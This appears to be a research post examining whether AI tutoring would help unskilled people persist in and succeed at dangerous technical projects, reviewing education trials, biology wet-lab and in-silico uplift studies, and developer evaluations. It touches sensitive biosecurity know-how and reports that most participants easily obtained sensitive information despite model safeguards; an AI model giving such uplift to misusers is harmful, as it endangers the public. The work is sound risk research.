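Righetti reviewed 15 cases of apparent hatred of humanity or longing for apocalypse to find people who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. He considered only three close to fitting that description: Kaczynski; the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological program; and Eric Harris, who built explosives and carried out a school shooting in 1999. He then added Ivins. Three of the four had advanced scientific training, a far higher proportion than in the general population.

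That doesn't mean scientists are more malicious. Amodei's point about educated terrorists applies here too. Skilled people get further, so a larger share of them end up on such a list. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 would-be misusers have a relevant doctorate, and that 1 in 5 of those 100 gets far enough to attract attention, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others. The record would then contain about 20 people with doctorates and 10 without. Someone reading it would conclude that two thirds of would-be misusers had doctorates, when the true figure is 1%.

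The same thing could produce a spurious positive correlation in larger databases. One that Righetti uses lists 13 attempts between 1993 and 2024 to obtain biological agents other than toxins. The education of about half of the people involved is unknown, and at least half of the rest had been to university, which leaves perhaps three or four graduates to draw conclusions from. Many cases also go unrecorded. For one poison, public sources show about eight incidents in the United States this century, yet some experts told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it.

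The people missing from the record are probably less skilled on average, since those who give up early leave few traces. But experts can be missing too. Amodei notes that capable attackers are hard to catch, and a trained biologist can plausibly explain nearly everything that would look suspicious in a novice. Where an organization chooses its members, as Hamas did, the record reflects the organization's preferences as well as the volunteers'.

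Almost anyone who wants to commit a school shooting or stabbing can, so these attacks are a better guide to who wants to kill, but they reveal little about which of those people would take on a long technical project.

### What cheaper learning would change

Suppose that 10,000 people have a dangerous skill and that AI tutoring teaches it to another 10,000. If the newcomers are as likely to attempt harm as the original 10,000, the expected number of attempts by skilled people doubles. If they are ten times as likely, it becomes eleven times as high. If they are a tenth as likely, it rises by only 10%. The disputed correlation between skill and intent can therefore affect the result as much as a hundredfold change in the number of people the tutor successfully teaches.

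If skilled people are less likely to intend harm, AI tutoring would probably increase misuse more than if skill and intent were unrelated. If long study stopped undisciplined people who wanted to do harm from becoming skilled, quicker study would let more of them acquire the skill. If careers restrained skilled people, someone who learned from a chatbot in a few months would have the skill without the job, colleagues or reputation to lose.

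Whether a positive correlation means that newcomers would be less dangerous than experts depends on why experts are more likely to try. In the invented example above, 10 in a million science graduates wanted mass harm, and few of them would try a virus, mostly because they had little chance of succeeding. If a tutor gave them a biologist's chances, and a third of those 10 then tried, the graduates' rate would rise from 0.03 to 3.3 per million, ten times the biologists' rate. Righetti's present-day figures are therefore compatible with Amodei's fear. Righetti's scenario with capable AI doubles the rate, which allows for only part of such a rise. Some of his reviewers didn't raise the rate at all in their own estimates, and one called doing so too speculative.

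Newcomers taught by AI would remain less dangerous than experts if experts are more likely to intend harm because they work in the field, and not because they are able to succeed. A professional grievance, access to a laboratory or years of thinking about disease might lead a biologist to an idea that wouldn't occur to anyone else. A tutor can teach someone the techniques Ivins knew, but that person wouldn't share his concern about saving a vaccine program.

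## Whether AI tutoring makes learning less effortful

Researchers have run many trials of AI help on students and programmers, but none on would-be misusers. These trials measure how fast people learn, how well they do with the AI, how much they can still do after losing it, and whether they are willing to continue. AI help can improve one of these and worsen another.

### Free courses and empty seats

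Good teaching was available free long before chatbots, but few students finished the courses. In the data on online courses that Righetti collected, only about 9% of students lasted six months. Not everyone who left found the work too hard, since some people enroll out of curiosity and others stop once they have learned what they came for.

No More Marking's *Can LLMs be personal tutors?* argues that pupils learned less when schools closed during the pandemic, even in countries where they had the internet and excellent online tools, because they lacked a classroom's structure and discipline. An AI tutor would face the same problem unless students preferred it to everything else on their screens. The essay also argues that explanations, which chatbots are good at, are overrated. Students like rereading them because it is easy and feels like understanding, but they learn more from answering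 questions, which is hard.

Someone secretly teaching themselves a harmful skill has no classroom, deadline or teacher. An AI tutor would therefore have to make the work much quicker, or make people more willing to do it.

### Speed

The best-known evidence that students learn faster with AI tutoring is *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 194 Harvard physics students took two lessons in consecutive weeks, one in class and the other with a purpose-built AI tutor. According to Bailey, they learned about twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of a 60-minute class.

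The class was a demanding comparison, because students worked through problems with an experienced instructor instead of listening to a lecture. But KQED reports that Kestin also prepared the tutor, giving it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class for the same activities. A person learning alone has nobody to prepare a tutor for each lesson. According to Harvard (2024), the researchers see the advantage in using a tutor to introduce difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving, but a would-be misuser would need to learn well beyond the introduction.

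In their main study of programmers, Shen and Tamkin found no significant difference in speed between people with and without AI. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The slowest AI users were four people who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors. They took 31 minutes on average and scored 24% on a quiz afterward. People who simply pasted in the AI's code took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%.

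These groups are very small, and weaker programmers may have needed more help with errors. But the result is some evidence against the idea that an AI tutor is most useful for finding a learner's mistakes. The tutor may help the learner get past a mistake without teaching them how to find the next one.

### Skill that lasts after the help ends

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that asked questions or supplied practice problems, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which a term later. Students then sat exams without AI. Compared with earlier years, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations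 more in the classes with AI, which would take an average student past about 63% of those without the tools.

General-purpose chatbots can also teach. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos, then tested them on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The AI group improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video group, or roughly two more correct answers out of 27. People taught by human tutors improved about as much. One of the AI tutors that matched the human tutors cost about seven cents a session, compared with around $75 an hour for a human.

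Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also tested what people remembered later. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let about half of them use any AI they liked. The students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later the gap was 0.21, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gain. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19.

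A study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so the extra 0.28 means that students with AI learned about 27% more in the same time. If that rate held throughout a long project, twelve months of study would take about nine and a half. On Righetti's curve for people who intend harm, which is separate from his figures for online students, 8% last twelve months and 11% last nine and a half. At the rate Kestin and colleagues found, the same study would take about five months, and 20% would last. Nobody has shown that the gains from a single lesson continue for a year, and study is only part of most projects. But on these figures, an ordinary chatbot lowers the effort barrier a little, while using a tutor as good as Kestin's for every lesson would lower it a lot.

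### Doing well with help and badly without it

Bailey describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than those without it. When they lost access, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers, improved performance on the practice problems by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

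Shen and Tamkin found a similar result among programmers. Everyone with AI finished the tasks, but they scored on average about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

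The results vary mainly because people use AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations and found that most had used AI to explain things. A handful had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing unaided, these students had no advantage. The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison alone can't show that delegation was the cause. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI tool more like a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of them.

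*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked the AI for help made no difference once the analysis controlled for that effort and their initial ability. So a tutor can help people learn more from an hour's work, but they still have to do the work themselves.

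People can produce good results with AI without fully understanding them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small game on a website. Half had an AI agent that edited the code for them. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. With the agent, novices' code was as accurate as experts', but the novices understood it less well. With the restricted chatbot, more skilled students wrote better code.

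Everyone then had to add features using only the restricted chatbot. The people who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code, which partly made up for not understanding it. Among people whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

AI help doesn't make every beginner competent. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, suggests that AI let people with a moderate understanding of the program finish work that similar people without AI couldn't. But even those with AI had trouble working out how the program fitted together and fixing their own solutions. Among the Microsoft developers in Choudhuri's survey, 36.9% described using AI to do work they couldn't do before. But they were already professional programmers, and the survey relied on their own accounts.

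### Whether people carry on

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) directly tested people's willingness to keep trying. They gave people a series of problems, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. Then they removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a reasonable sign of giving up.

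| Final problems, without AI | People | Solved (had AI before / never had it) | Skipped (had AI before / never had it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with better controls | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because it screened out weak students less effectively in the AI group. In the second, the difference in skipping could be due to chance. But the people who said they had used AI mainly to get answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. These two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

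Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI make unaided work feel slower and harder than it used to, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect persisted until the next day. While people had the assistant, they skipped problems less often than those without it. A would-be misuser who never loses access might therefore give up less often, at least on problems the AI can solve.

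Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which more than 200 chess students trained with an AI tutor for three months, which is closer to the length of a real project. All received automatic tips at important moments, and some could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Those who could ask improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. The students who could ask did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were having the AI reveal the best move every three or four moves. They told the researchers they knew this was bad for their chess. Many also enjoyed it less, and one said they would rather think for themselves than use the button.

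This is a reason to doubt that a determined learner would use AI only as a tutor. It is also evidence against the idea that AI tutoring makes months of study more bearable, since the students with the most help became less engaged. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either kind of help was better than ordinary practice.

In other studies, the effects on enjoyment and effort are mixed. Contractor and Reyes's students rated their task 11% more enjoyable with AI, though the difference may be due to chance. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose, but measures of engagement such as attendance and completed homework didn't detectably change. One instructor said that some students used the AI a lot "while the rest used it once".

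For hands-on skills, AI tutoring may take more mental effort than human instruction. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants in total. Experts rated learners with AI tutors slightly higher than learners with human instructors, but the learners with AI tutors reported more mental effort unrelated to the skill itself. The evidence is weak, and a simulator that tracks a trainee's movements gives an AI system far more information about their performance than a chatbot would have about someone working at home.

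### Who benefits most

AI tutoring is less of a worry if it mainly helps people who were already disciplined than if it helps everyone equally. The most direct evidence comes from *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), in which 334 university students studied part of an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then took a test without AI. Some had only the book, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after ten minutes.

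Students with access to the AI tutor, whether throughout or after a delay, scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on average. Those with access throughout gained 0.34, while those who had to wait gained 0.13, which could be chance. Fischer and colleagues had expected the delay to help by making students read first. Most students with access throughout didn't use the tutor immediately. On average they read for nearly six minutes before asking it anything.

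The gains seemed to depend on self-control. Students who said they seldom put off important study gained 0.35, while procrastinators gained about 0.13. Students who didn't much mind being bored gained 0.50, and those who did mind gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons only suggestive, because the groups were small and the study made several comparisons. The students also worked in a laboratory, where they couldn't leave early or open other websites. At home, where an easily bored person has more ways to stop studying, the difference between the groups might be larger.

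Yao found something similar over a longer period among 10,419 competitive programmers. Those whose practice records showed more signs of AI replacing their own work generally improved more slowly. The exceptions were programmers who had been on the rosters of elite contests. Yao suggests that these contests, which ban AI, select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But among the chess students, even strong players asked for too much help, and those who played for love of the game did so only somewhat less.

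If these patterns hold more widely, AI tutoring would strengthen the connection between discipline and skill, because an impatient person would gain less from the same tutor than a patient one. Amodei expects AI to break that connection. But Fischer and colleagues found larger gains among students who started out knowing less, so a patient person entering a new field might gain a lot. Kaufman's careful would-be misusers are closer to that kind of person than Amodei's disturbed loner is.

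The pattern reverses when people perform with AI's help. Students' programming background hardly affected the quality of the code they finished with Balepur and colleagues' agent. AI may do little to make undisciplined people skilled but still let them produce some of what skilled people can.

### When dependence is no protection

To a teacher, a pupil who can do algebra only with a chatbot hasn't learned algebra, because the pupil will face exams, harder courses and perhaps a job without the chatbot. A would-be misuser may need to succeed only once, with the AI open while they work. In that case, it doesn't matter to them whether they could later do the work without it.

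The Turkish results give a rough idea of how much access someone would need before relying on AI paid off. With the ordinary chatbot, pupils did 1.48 times as well as the others while they had it, and 0.83 times as well afterwards. Suppose those proportions applied to every part of a project, and that the person had AI for a share *a* of the work. On average they would do better than someone who never used it if

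1.48*a* + 0.83(1 − *a*) > 1

which is true when *a* is more than about 26%. Someone who had AI for half of the work would do about 15% better overall, despite having learned less. School mathematics is nothing like a weapons project, so the 26% isn't a forecast. But it shows that a tool can make people worse at working alone and still leave them better off, as long as they seldom have to.

The calculation assumes that doing well on one part can make up for doing badly on another, which is often false. Someone who has avoided practice may fail at one essential step, such as delicate work by hand, no matter how well the rest has gone.

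Dependent users also have trouble recognizing failure. When code doesn't run, even a beginner can see that something is wrong and ask again. In other kinds of work, a mistake may stay hidden until the end. The novices in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, who understood their own code less well, would have trouble finding such a mistake. In a course, teachers and graders can catch it, but someone working in secret has to go without that help or rely on the AI to check its own advice.

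Dependence on the AI therefore gives the most protection when the work is physical, mistakes are hard to see and the person may lose access to the AI. It gives the least when someone can do the whole task on a computer and test the result immediately.

### From students to would-be misusers

Most of these experiments also made it easier to persist than it would be for someone studying alone. Researchers chose the topic, prepared suitable material and paid people or gave them credit for finishing. Northcutt and colleagues dropped sessions that were incomplete or showed little effort, so their results, like those of most of these trials, describe people who stayed. Dropping those sessions is sensible for measuring how well a tutor teaches, but it leaves out people who give up or make little effort, who matter most for the effort barrier.

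Students may also be more capable than most would-be misusers, since they have already got into a university. But they may be less motivated, since few people care as much about an economics test as a fanatic cares about a cause. These differences have opposite effects, and the trials don't show which is larger. The tutors in the trials cooperated fully, whereas a commercial chatbot may refuse to help with a harmful project.

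*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no detectable difference between versions of ChatGPT in how much students learned from ordinary coursework. One possible reason is that the tasks rarely needed anything the older versions couldn't do. A better model might help much more with skills at the edge of what AI can explain.

The evidence is also weakest for longer and harder learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, found little evidence on whether people can apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later. Both abilities would matter in a project that lasted months and departed from the instructions.

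Average scores can also hide who improved. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI moved students in the middle of the range up but left the numbers at the very top and bottom largely unchanged. Their first test had only five questions, too few to settle the matter. Still, a dangerous project might need someone to become highly skilled, and a tool that turns poor students into fair ones could raise the average without producing many more highly skilled people.

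## What laboratory trials show about novices with AI help

Students in most education trials only had to understand something, but a beginner in a laboratory also has to make something physically work, and explaining a failure well doesn't count as success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work.

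Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which works on preventing pandemics. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say neither had authority over the design.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They came in five days a week for eight weeks, for a total of 39 four-hour sessions.

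The laboratory had everything participants needed except instructions. The researchers described each of the five tasks only as a goal, so participants had to find a method, pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. 76 people had only the internet, and 77 had the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned. Neither group could email or message anyone for advice.

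Three of the tasks formed the core of the trial. Together they stand in for the laboratory side of making a virus, though the researchers used only low-risk materials. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
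| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Five people did so without AI and four did with it. This difference is no evidence that AI made people less likely to succeed, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

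The small number of successes also made a benefit hard to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the rate they saw without AI.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference and is unlikely to have tripled the average person's chances. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which is a reason to give it less weight.

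The AI group's advantage looks more consistent when the tasks are broken into steps. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, all but the last step in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than independent tests would give, because people had to complete one step to reach the next, so an early lead carried forward.

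Biosecurity experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the result and each other's answers.

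Those forecasters also thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. We would expect that doubling if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk and that quarter grew fivefold. The forecasters may also have doubted that a gain in a well-equipped laboratory would carry over to a real attack.

The cell task was easier than expected. It requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which students usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of people with only the internet completed it. This is evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge, at least for one basic technique.

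### Fewer failures, similar effort

The trial also provides some evidence on the effort barrier. AI seems to have helped people get started, since a larger share of the AI group began the tasks, and in the DNA task they first requested supplies sooner. On the two easiest tasks, AI also reduced the time and the number of failed attempts before success. People who learned to measure liquids accurately needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without. For growing cells, the median was three attempts with AI and four without. Half of the AI group had succeeded in growing cells by day 31, while the other group took until day 45 to reach the same share.

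If AI shortened a whole project in the same proportion, a twelve-month project would take a little over eight months. On Righetti's curve for people who intend harm, the share who persist long enough to finish would rise from 8% to 12%. But the trial found no clear time saving on the harder tasks, which a real project would also include.

The work didn't feel much easier with AI. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average effort score fell from 5.7 in both groups to 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without. Frustration fell from 5.1 in both groups to 4.1 with AI and 4.5 without. The gaps between the groups are small compared with the differences between individuals. People who had left by the last week no longer answered, so the final scores may miss some of the most frustrated participants.

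People can fail less often and still find the work just as hard. Someone who needs three attempts instead of four still has to concentrate for four hours at a time. Whether that person is less likely to quit depends on whether people quit because each day is unpleasant or because they keep failing, and the questionnaire can't show which.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. People without AI had access to the same videos, so AI had less to add. The preference for YouTube also suggests that the internet had already made this kind of self-study much easier before chatbots arrived.

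Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Someone studying alone who lost confidence in an AI tutor might well give up.

People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells either. The extra use may still have helped, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph can be a good way to ask what has gone wrong. Righetti thinks many participants may have been slow to learn how to get the most out of AI. If so, the trial underestimates what a practised user would gain.

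### Paying people to persist

Few participants dropped out, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the other group attended fewer, so there is no sign that AI affected people's willingness to attend.

Participants had good reasons to attend anyway. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. It advertised at universities in the Boston area, on social media and recruitment sites, and at community events. One advert, Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist*, offered $333.33 a week and a $1,000 completion bonus, for a total of $5,000, plus snacks and a certificate. The advert's dates and tasks differ from those of the final trial, so the pay may have differed too.

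The advert also asked for a grade average above 3.5 out of 4 and no convictions or academic disciplinary record. Hong and colleagues don't list these requirements, so some participants may not have met them. But the participants who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. Amodei's disturbed loner is very different from a good student who can commit to eight weeks of mornings or afternoons.

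The trial's conditions therefore did much to keep participants going, whereas the effort of self-study is supposed to protect the public by making people give up. A would-be misuser working alone has no wages, fixed hours or colleagues nearby, and has to keep the project secret. We can't tell from the trial how many people would have quit after repeatedly failing to keep cells alive if they hadn't been paid.

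For someone studying alone, the gain from AI is roughly

(gain in the share who keep going) × (gain in success among those who keep going)

and the trial mainly measures the second part. Take the pooled estimate of 1.4 for that part. If AI also doubled the share of people who kept going without pay, the total gain would be 2.8. If AI made them less persistent, as it did in some of the short experiments by Liu and colleagues, and cut that share by 30%, the gain would vanish. Both figures for persistence are invented. Even this formula is too simple, because the extra people whom AI kept going might be less able than the rest.

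The success rates may be higher or lower than a would-be misuser's would be. Participants had wages and a laboratory, which would raise their chances. But they weren't allowed to study the techniques outside the sessions, while a determined misuser could study at any time. Their pay also rewarded attendance more than success, so some may not have tried very hard.

All nine people who completed the core tasks were among the 128 with good attendance, and the other 119 in that group still didn't finish. This supports the view that most people who don't quit will fail anyway, at least within eight weeks, but it doesn't show that they would have failed after a year. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about one month of full-time work. If Righetti's months of effort are full-time months, the trial ended about where his curve begins.

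Participants also didn't have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, which are obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one continuous piece of work. Some of the tasks they did were simpler than their real equivalents. AI might help with some of the omitted work, but the trial can't show how much.

It also leaves open whether AI breaks the correlation between discipline and skill, as Amodei expects. Hong and colleagues found no clear differences in how much AI helped people with different reasoning ability or experience of biology and AI. They didn't report a similar comparison for patience or self-control. A better test of persistence would teach a harmless skill, pay people the same whether or not they came back, and count how many did.

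### When the tutor is wrong

Assembling DNA was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. This is odd, because much of the task is planning on a computer, where AI ought to be strongest. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND offered an explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after reviewing participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI.

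Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested supplies for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed in the lab work.

According to the notebooks, however, many people had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces of DNA and another 4 had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from the original count.

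Much of the failure therefore came from bad plans, and the AI models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed part of this, reporting that the models often got this task wrong and that people with AI requested supplies sooner but weren't much quicker to request the right ones.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the people without AI. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, it is less than double the rate without AI, and 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed.

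Failures like these are especially discouraging, because more practice can't rescue a bad plan and a beginner may blame their own clumsiness.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They conclude that future trials could find a larger gain. SecureBio researchers had already argued that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, so they might be expected to favor this conclusion, but the count of failed plans comes from participants' own notebooks. The prediction about newer models is less certain, because better answers to old questions don't show that a model can help a beginner through the rest of the work.

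### Biology on a computer

AI made a much bigger difference on tasks that didn't involve hands-on lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

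The samples were small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer tasks. Most did only one task, either with AI or without it.

The multiple of 4.16 is also less impressive than it sounds, because people with AI still got most of the answers wrong. A critique called *Novice Uplift?* notes that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those figures is 3.4, so the published multiple presumably includes some adjustment.

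Experts using the internet but not AI had taken four of the tests, and beginners with AI beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time, while Zhang and colleagues say the beginners had ample time. Still, beginners with AI don't normally come close to experts, whatever the time limit, so the result is some evidence that AI can make up for missing knowledge.

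AI models working alone often scored higher than beginners using AI. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people weren't getting the best out of the models. It also means that a person could often have done better by giving the AI the whole problem and copying its answer, which takes very little patience or skill. Participants in the Active Site trial couldn't do that because the AI couldn't perform the physical lab work.

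The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better AI is unlikely to explain why the gain was fourfold on a computer but only about 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The participants and scoring also differed, but the simplest explanation is that the models were much more useful for answering questions than for guiding beginners through laboratory work.

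Like Active Site, Zhang and colleagues didn't test persistence. Most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals don't seem to have added much effort. But only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its stricter ASL-3 protections. The 89.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well stricter safeguards would have worked.

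### Trials by developers and governments

AI developers have mostly tested planning. In two-day trials Anthropic ran in 2025, biodefense experts graded people's written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with the internet alone, and their plans contained far fewer errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

Developers' trials may also pay people to keep going. Mercor's undated advert for an unnamed AI lab, *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)*, offers science and engineering graduates from outside biology $40 an hour for 16 hours of work over two days. The total of $640 would be enough to keep most people working for both days.

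Anthropic also ran a small hands-on trial in 2024, in which eight people tried basic laboratory techniques. It found no sign that AI helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many suppose. But a trial can't detect a benefit from AI if everyone succeeds. Active Site's core tasks had the opposite problem, as they were so hard that almost everyone failed. Its best evidence that AI helped comes from growing cells, where the success rate was closer to half.

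The British government's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion in its late 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for a demanding virology procedure. The institute also found that AI models were much more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments.

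The fivefold figure is close to the gain that Zhang and colleagues found, and both measure what people can write. The institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That is a stronger claim about practical skill, but it shows uplift only if people without AI do worse. In the Active Site trial, many people without AI also succeeded at the cell task. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including the institute's, as short or as small pilots of ten people or fewer.

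The trials found fairly consistently that AI helps beginners write better plans and answer harder questions. Results for hands-on lab work varied more, and the largest trial found the smallest clear benefit. None of the trials followed people who could quit without losing money.

### Trials with newer models

All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. According to METR, four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was under way. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organize and run. Righetti suggests running new trials about every six months, and using them to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each new model reliably predict what people can do with AI help.

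OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, makes one of those quicker tests more realistic, with 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. Tests built from published charts tend to miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI says that models still fall short in places. A tutor that could interpret messy results would be much more useful to someone who is stuck, but the test included no beginners, so it can't show whether they would give the AI the right data or follow its advice correctly.

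Active Site has begun recruiting for further studies of its own. *Research Protocol Technician (non-biological STEM)* advertises an eight-week round from June to August 2026, and *Research Protocol Technician* advertises another from 24 September to 20 November. In the autumn round, people with little laboratory experience do tasks similar to those of 2025, with or without AI, and get no technical help from staff or each other. Active Site had not published results from either round by early December 2026.

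The autumn advert mentions about 40 other people working in the laboratory. If that is everyone in the round, it is much smaller than the first trial, and only a large gain could be distinguished from chance. A gain of 1.4 could easily be missed again.

The trial's stated aim is to learn how people with little experience "teach themselves" laboratory techniques, which is close to the question of how much the effort of self-study protects the public. Participants earn $26.25 an hour, or about $4,200 over the eight weeks, plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. The results may show whether 2026 models make people better at laboratory work, but wages will again keep many participants who might otherwise have quit.

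## Computer crime and recorded cases of AI use by unskilled offenders

Computer crime is one field where researchers can observe people who intend harm without having to pay them to keep trying. The crimes require little more than a laptop, and they leave a record of victims, arrests and years of online conversation. Offenders had ways to avoid the effort of learning long before chatbots existed.

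### Paying someone else to have the skill

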